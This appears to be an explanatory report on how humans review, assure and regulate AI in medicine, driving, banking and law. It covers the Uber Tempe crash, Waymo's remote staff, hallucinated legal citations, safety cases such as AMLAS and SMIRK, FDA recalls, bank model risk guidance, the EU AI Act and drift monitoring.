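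These trials used written cases, but Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model in routine care with OpenAI. Clinicians made their own notes and decisions, and the model warned them if it detected a likely mistake. The 2025 study, which OpenAI helped to write, covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Because the model checks the clinician's work, the clinician's own decision stands if the model misses a mistake.

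### The Uber crash in Tempe

A person supervising a self-driving car may have only seconds to step in, while a doctor can usually look at a scan again. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, and the woman was pushing her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

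| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
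| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to handle emergencies. But the software did not alert the driver when the delay began, only a fifth of a second before the crash.

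The Uber safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

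Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and relied on the human operator instead. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided hitting her in 17.

The driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes fatal Tesla crashes in which inattentive drivers also did not realize that the car still needed their judgment. Improving the software can therefore do less good than expected. If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 40%, the share of cases with an uncaught error rises from 0.5%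 to 0.6%.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo's robotaxis carry no safety driver. In a confusing situation, the car can send a question and its camera views to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. Waymo said in a 2024 blog post that the car's software keeps control of the driving.

Remote workers can help a car that has already stopped, but they can't prevent a sudden collision. At 17 mph, a car travels about 15 m in the two seconds a remote worker might need to understand the video and respond. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car was going 17 mph when a student ran into the road from between two vehicles. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

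Remote workers can also introduce errors, as when one gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If the cars asked for help in 2,000 of these encounters each week and workers were right 99.9% of the time, the workers would give about two wrong answers a week.

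A car must also detect when it needs help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. Many cars may also request help at once. If 1,000 cars each made one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, about eight workers would be busy at any moment. If a power cut made every car send a request every five minutes, the company would need 100 workers. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout disabled traffic lights. Waymo said a surge of requests for confirmation had caused delays, and some of its cars blocked traffic while they waited.

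### Why lawyers keep filing unchecked work

Lawyers usually have hours or days to check a draft, and they have a duty to do so. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers who use AI must check its output, and that how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. Courts have still dealt with more than 2,000 cases involving hallucinated material.

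Human review misses errors partly because proper checking, which means reading every case cited, takes up much of the time that AI saves. At 10 minutes per citation, checking a brief with 20 citations takes more than three hours. If 1% of citations are wrong, a lawyer will spend an average of nearly 17 hours checking for each error found. A lawyer who skips the check will usually suffer no consequences, which makes it easier to skip the next one.

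Some lawyers check a model's answer by asking the same model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and it said yes. The judge later fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. A second answer from the same model is not an independent check, because whatever led it to invent a case can also lead it to confirm that the case is real.

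Adding reviewers reduces errors only if each one reads the sources, and when several people work on a document, each may assume that another has checked it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second law firm, which used the material in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute discovered the problem when he looked up decisions that had interested him, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

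### Designs that make review work better

Reviewers are less likely to follow a wrong suggestion if they record their own answer before seeing the machine's, though they may still defer to it afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then reconsidered after seeing an AI system's output. Some changed a rating because the system had flagged something they had missed, and others did so because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the system was the main reason. A hospital can keep the first answer and send any disagreement to another radiologist, without revealing which answer came from the software. The extra review takes radiologists' time and reduces the savings that may have led the hospital to buy the software.

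Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases where the machine is least certain. Suppose a network gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and a radiologist has time to read 100 carefully and catches 90% of the errors among them. A random 100 would contain about five errors, leaving about 45 uncorrected. If the 100 scans with the least certain results contain 30 of the errors, the radiologist catches 27 and only 23 remain. Errors also make up 30% of what the radiologist reads, instead of 5%, which should make it easier to stay alert. In the MASAI trial, which used a similar approach, a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk score.

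Reviewers who check only the network's low-confidence results miss the errors it makes with high confidence. A network that relies on a shortcut can make such errors, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the confident results.

Organizations can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports have long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener notices. A hospital could mix old scans with deliberately wrong results into a radiologist's work, and a law firm could put a false quotation into a draft and remove it before filing. Waymo could show its remote workers recorded scenes of school buses, with no car waiting for the answer.

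If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, about 0.2% to 1.1% of its results would still be wrong after review. Planted errors may also help reviewers stay attentive by giving them something to find. But the estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about.

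## How a safety case deals with what is not known

A company that has tested a network, added a guard and measured how often its reviewers catch errors still has to explain why these steps justify releasing the system. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case can show exactly where the company needed the missing theory of how networks fail and what it relied on instead, though it does not supply that theory.

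### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three main parts of a safety case. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that support a claim. The argument links claims and evidence in a hierarchy, where each step derives a claim from subclaims or evidence, up to a single top claim. Developers also make assumptions, which are claims they accept without supporting them in that part of the case. A team working on a car's cameras might assume that the brakes meet their specification, because another team is responsible for them.

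A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a developer claims that a network recognizes road closures. A recording in which it misses one is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that the test recordings come from the same construction sites as the training recordings is an undercutting defeater. The network may still recognize closures at other sites, but its test score is no longer strong evidence that it does.

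### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. They developed it at the University of York, and it has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the network must meet. They can ask less of it if another component provides a backup.
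2. **Requirements.** They turn these into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians", for example, might become a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian the network's outline may be.
3. **Data.** They specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons for their choices.
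5. **Verification.** Other people test the network on data that the developers have not seen, and look for realistic ways to make it fail.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the network inside the whole system, list the errors they expect from it, and arrange to monitor their assumptions during use.

Each stage ends with a template argument for the developers to complete. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking that data are complete by counting combinations of conditions. In their example, a network must recognize 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven types of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot have data for every combination. The developers must then list the gaps and explain why these do not make the system unsafe.

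### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so even a perfect AMLAS argument could not show that a car will stay out of a closed lane once the network has recognized the closure. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole system. According to the National Academies, this case covers design decisions, risk assessments and tests, and changes along with the product. The standard lists topics that developers must address but sets no maximum crash rate. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for measurements during operation that would reveal when a claim has become false.

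ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Its recommendations include backup components, robustness tests and more varied training data. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the specification the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. They also credit UL 4600 with requiring rigorous justification for safety claims, but conclude that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

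### A worked fragment: recognizing road closures

Suppose a company wants its cars to drive on the freeways of one city in dry weather and daylight, at up to 65 mph (29 m/s). The numbers and evidence in this example are invented. The top claim of this fragment is that, under these conditions, no car will enter a closed lane because its network failed to report the closure in time. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 155 m to stop. The company therefore requires the network to report closures at least 160 m ahead and to miss no more than one closure in 1,000.

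| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the closures that cars will encounter | A count of recordings for 768 combinations of marking, road layout, sun position, cloud and obstruction, with a list of gaps | Closures may differ in ways that nobody listed |
| The network misses no more than one closure in 1,000 | No misses among 3,000 closures that the developers had not seen | Many recordings may come from the same few sites |
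| The car detects when it is leaving its permitted conditions | Track tests with rain, fading light and a dirty lens | An unusual closure in good weather may raise no alarm |
| A fallback stops the car if the network misses a closure | Track tests of a lidar check that brakes for cones and barriers, with the network switched off | Some closures have signs but nothing in the road |

If the 3,000 closures are an independent random sample of those the cars will encounter, the company can be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than one in 1,000. The evidence about any one combination is much weaker, because each has only about four recordings. A network that misses half of all closures with a given combination would still have a 6% chance of detecting all four.

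The argument also has a gap, because the evidence on data and performance covers closures that the company has recorded, while the top claim is about closures that its cars have yet to encounter. The company therefore needs another claim, that the network will handle new closures as well as it handled the recorded ones. A theory of failure would support this claim, because engineers could use it to show that the five listed properties are the ones that affect the network's output, and that the network behaves predictably between the recorded cases.

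Collecting more recordings narrows the gap but does not close it. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes carmakers' efforts to gather every possible driving scenario from real and simulated vehicles, and says it is unclear how to tell when they have enough. The company should therefore state the missing step as an assumption and limit the harm that would result if the assumption is false.

A safety case can use wider margins. The car needs about 85 m to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s², so the 160 m requirement leaves 75 m, or 2.6 seconds, for a late report. The margin does not help if the network never reports the closure.

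The company can also narrow the operating conditions, for instance by keeping its cars off freeways where the road agency has planned work. This works only for closures known in advance, so it will not help when police close a lane after a crash.

Finally, the company can commit to watching for failures and withdrawing the service if they occur. Before release, it might promise to stop all freeway driving if one car enters a closed lane or if the fallback steps in twice in a week. Suppose the fleet encounters 500 closures a week. If the network misses one in 100, it will miss about five a week, and the company will soon notice the problem. A fault that affects one closure in 100,000 would take nearly four years to appear, on average, and passengers bear the risk until it does. Waymo used all three methods after its construction-zone incidents, and its cars still entered closed lanes months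 later.

### Recording the remaining doubt

Some defeaters will remain after this work. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, developers record these as residual doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that someone must accept the unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. For the road-closure network, developers might record that the company has only 11 recordings of closures marked by signs alone and that the lidar check cannot detect such closures. They should also record how often these closures are expected to occur, which manager accepted the risk, and what events would reopen the question.

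*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) summarizes three kinds of residual doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby identified. The logic may be faulty, the evidence may be too weak, or a logically valid step may be unsound in the setting where people use the system. The paper adds a fourth kind, doubt about outside events the developer cannot control, such as a road agency switching to a new type of barrier. Monitoring during operation is one way to manage that doubt.

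Developers sometimes summarize their progress by counting defeaters, so that 18|20 means they have resolved 18 out of 20. The count does not measure how much confidence anyone should have, because a company could raise it to 28|30 by adding ten trivial defeaters and resolving them all, while the two serious ones remained unresolved.

### Why confidence cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of its four subclaims. If the doubts were independent, the probability that all four are true would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. In this example they are not independent, because engineers used the same list of closure types to decide what to record, what to test and what the fallback should detect.

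Suppose there is a 4% chance that the list omits an important type of closure, in which case all four subclaims are false. Otherwise, each has an independent 1% chance of being false. The company's confidence in each subclaim is still about 95%, but the probability that all four are true is 0.96 × 0.99⁴, or about 92%, so the company was too pessimistic when it multiplied its confidence in the four subclaims together.

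Treating related doubts as independent makes a company too optimistic about a backup, as when two perception networks miss the same pedestrians. Multiplying the 5% doubts about the network and the fallback gives a 0.25% chance that both subclaims are false, but the true figure is about 4%. A company that does not know how its doubts are related can safely add them to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one subclaim is false. For four doubts of 5%, that limit is 20%. The chance that two particular subclaims are both false cannot exceed 5%.

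For their valet parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance represent some of these connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. The result depends on someone having drawn the right connections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats calculating confidence as a research topic, and says that engineers often just judge whether the remaining defeaters still matter. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results.

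### A published safety case

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released a framework for its case in 2021, but this lists claims without the evidence behind them. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They published both the software and the full safety case for its learned component. SMIRK is designed for a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case required 34 documents and other items.

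The case covers two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking when nobody is there. On the verification images, the network missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 m, far below the 7% limit. But it made false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 m, more than twice the 0.1% limit. Adding an out-of-distribution detector reduced false detections to 0.015% but raised the share of missed pedestrians to 3.2%, about 18 times the earlier figure. The system then met both requirements.

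The 7% limit also applies to an average. When pedestrians were partly out of view, the network missed 16% of them, and the network and detector together missed 22%. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in a log of expected errors. They also noted that the detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the person 20 m away or less. Testing every pair can miss a failure that requires three conditions, like the one behind Waymo's collision at an intersection with a police officer. Another limitation, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge, is that a simulator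 contains only what someone puts in it. They tested for unnecessary braking with a few simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, so the results are little guide to how SMIRK would respond to real roadside objects.

### Criticisms and replies

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A company that has already announced a launch date for its robotaxis has a similar reason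 to treat the safety case as paperwork.

Developers also choose most of the evidence. They decide which scenarios to test, when to stop testing and which results to include. In the SMIRK project, three of the authors decided whether the system had passed its final tests. Outsiders can check that judgment because the project published its results, but they usually can't do the same for a commercial product.

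There is also little proof that safety cases reduce accidents. The accidents they are meant to prevent are rare, and industries often adopt them along with other reforms. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed its regulator and many of its rules. Any later improvement could have come from those changes.

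Supporters reply that independent reviewers can correct a developer's bias, which is why UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticized the adviser for failing to do its job properly. Reviewers are more likely to find problems if they can see failed tests as well as successful ones, run their own tests and delay the release.

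Assurance 2.0 addresses the bias more directly. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), concedes that existing safety cases served traditional systems well but have worked poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning, and it calls for a systematic search for defeaters. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), developers should write counter-cases, which argue against their own claims, to reduce confirmation bias. For the road-closure network, one team could try to prove that the car will enter a closed lane. It might consider cones knocked over by the wind, or an officer waving traffic away from a lane with no markings.

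This is a sensible response to Leveson's criticism, but a team can raise only the doubts it thinks of. Researchers could measure how much the search for doubts helps by planting flaws in safety cases and comparing how many of the flaws reviewers find with and without it.

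## Approval, monitoring and recall in the four sectors

A company can promise in its safety case to stop freeway service after one car enters a closed lane. The promise protects people only if someone notices the incident and has the power to stop the cars. In the United States, different parties have the power to stop a system in each sector.

| Sector | Before release | After release | Who can stop the system |
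|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The FDA clears or approves software that counts as a medical device | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The manufacturer, the hospital or the FDA |
| Driving | Companies certify their own vehicles; California also requires permits | Companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates possible defects | The company, NHTSA or, in California, the state |
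| Finance | Banks validate their own models | Banks compare predictions with results, and examiners may review this work | The bank, or its regulator if a practice is unsafe or illegal |
| Law | Nobody has to approve the tool | Opponents and judges check what lawyers file | The lawyer or firm; courts penalize users |

None of these arrangements requires a developer to predict which inputs a network will get wrong.

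### Clearing medical devices

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress excluded some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The requirements for software that does count as a device depend on its risk. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Most AI devices use a third route, 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. When the FDA's list contained 1,247 AI devices, 1,195 of them (96%) had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health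 Technologies*.

Mesko put the list at 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices and invited comments until October 19. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no requirements. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on, since another company may change that model.

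A 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective study, which follows patients from the time they are tested or treated, as the MASAI mammography trial did. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices on the FDA's December 2025 list to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three of those for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some of the others probably do jobs that don't warrant such a trial, such as sharpening an image, and the search may have missed unregistered trials. Even so, hospitals have evidence about patient outcomes for hardly any of the AI products they can buy.

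### Software changes agreed in advance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change it generally has to make another submission, which is awkward for a developer who retrains a network every few months. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

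- a description of the planned changes, which might include retraining on images from more types of scanner
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing each change
- an assessment of how the changes could affect patients

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly classifies as negative). The developers had to keep the final test patients out of the training data and check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

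Such a plan can stop a manufacturer from releasing a version that is clearly worse on average, but it gives less protection against new errors in small groups. Suppose the test set includes 40 patients with the disease from one subgroup, and the old version identifies 36 of them while the new one identifies 33. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the new version might also miss far more of these patients in use.

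Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). For 28% of the plans, the public record lacked at least one recommended element, so outsiders could not tell exactly what the manufacturer might change or how it would test the result. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 17%, but it covered only part of that year's devices, which may explain some of the difference.

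### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could produce several events. They found 182 events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

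Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. It could also be that large companies sell more units and so receive more complaints, which would make their faults easier to discover.

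These figures do not measure how often neural networks fail. The FDA's list includes whole machines that contain some AI, and 27 of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had nothing to do with a network. Even a diagnostic error can come from a sensor or ordinary code. The study may also undercount failures, because it leaves out faults that a manufacturer fixed with an update it did not label a recall, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to accumulate recalls. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

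A later study gives weaker support for the link between missing evidence and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no difference. Half of the recalled devices had been authorized for more than 458 days before the recall, and a quarter for about three years or more.

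### Self-certification and permits for cars

A US carmaker does not need federal approval before selling a new model. It certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. The standards do not include a general test of driving ability, so a company can put driving software on the road without showing a federal regulator how well it drives.

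Federal oversight of driverless cars mostly begins after release. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. A company that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. A recall does not necessarily take cars off the road. The construction-zone filing published by NHTSA shows that 79 days passed between the first listed event and the day every driverless Waymo car had the repaired software. In the meantime, passengers depended on restrictions that Waymo itself chose.

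California can act before a crash as well as after one. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger service. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, 22 days after a crash in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV also used its power over permits in November 2026 to remove Waymo's driverless cars from freeways while leaving them on other streets.

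### Model risk in banks

US bank regulators do not approve individual models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7 on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

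Under the new guidance, validators examine the model's design, compare its output with what later happened, and monitor it as products, customers and markets change. They normally do the first round of validation before the bank uses the model. A bank with an urgent need can start using it earlier if it limits that use or watches the model more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

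The regulators accept that banks may be unable to evaluate the theory behind some models. For such a model, they suggest comparing it with others or measuring how interpretable it is. The comparison may miss errors that the models share. The guidance asks banks to consider whether several of their own models depend on the same data or assumptions, but no bank can tell from its own records whether other banks' models reject the same applicants.

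The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It covers neural networks that predict defaults but excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to decide how to control them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of these systems "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) from the consulting firm CRA.

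### Courts and legal tools

In law, oversight begins when a lawyer or litigant files a document. A judge who finds an invented citation can strike the filing, impose a fine or refer a lawyer to a disciplinary body. Some judges have also set their own rules on AI use. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule that year but decided against it in 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for what they filed.

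These penalties give users a reason to check their work, but they do not fix the software. When a court fines a lawyer, the tool stays on sale, and its developer may never hear about the error. Regulators can use consumer law against some developers. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

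### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets common duties for "high-risk" systems in several sectors. The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It does not include research tools for lawyers. AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval laws.

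The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document the design, keep automatic logs, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. An outside body takes part in the assessment of medical devices, but providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products. After release, providers must monitor performance and report serious incidents, and national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

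The Act originally required these duties to start in August 2026 and August 2027. EU legislators have postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and court research, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Like the FDA, the EU lets providers agree on changes in advance. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider that wrote only "periodic retraining on new data" would tell the assessors very little about the network later used on patients.

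### How monitoring finds unknown failures

Incident reports can reveal failures that no developer imagined, because a doctor or passenger can describe an event that no test included. But someone has to notice the failure, connect it to the software and report it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. If a network starts missing 8% of cancers instead of 5%, each miss still looks like the ones doctors already expect. Reports can also omit the most important facts. In its first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash, Cruise did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty.

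Drift statistics detect changes without waiting for anyone to complain. The FDA discussed using monitoring plans for this purpose in draft guidance in 2025, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. A measure that lenders often use is the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands by score and compares the current share in each band with the share when the bank built the model:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

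Here eᵢ is the original share in band i and aᵢ is the current one. Suppose the low, middle and high bands originally held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants. If they now hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is about 0.06. If they instead hold 25%, 30% and 45%, it is about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, lenders treat a value below 0.1 as a sign of stability and one above 0.25 as a reason to investigate.

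The bank can calculate the index every day because the calculation does not require repayment data. The index can therefore miss the most serious failures, such as a rise in defaults after house prices fall, if the applications do not change.

Outcome audits can catch this problem by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. They need the correct answer for each case (the ground truth), which often arrives late. If a bank makes 10,000 loans a month and needs a year to see whether borrowers default, it will have made 120,000 loans with a broken model before the first month's results are complete. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

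One organization may also have too few cases to detect a change. Suppose a hospital's network checks scans containing 60 cancers a year, and its miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected number of misses rises from three to six. Even at the old rate, chance would produce six or more misses in about 8% of years, so the hospital could not be sure that anything had changed. If 50 such hospitals pooled their results, the rise from 150 to 300 misses would be unmistakable. Pooling would hide a fault that affected only one hospital, so the hospitals would also need to compare results by scanner and site.

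No US rule requires hospitals to share results in this way. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after release, while some in the industry say its existing powers are enough.

### Gradual release and the people exposed to it

Many failures will appear only in use, so the strongest argument for gradual release is that it limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. Suppose a diagnostic program has a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, and investigators recognize it once they have five reports, each of which arrives eight weeks after the harm. If hospitals use the program on 100,000 scans a week, the fault harms ten patients a week, and about 85 will have been harmed before investigators recognize it. At 1,000 scans a week, about six will have been harmed.

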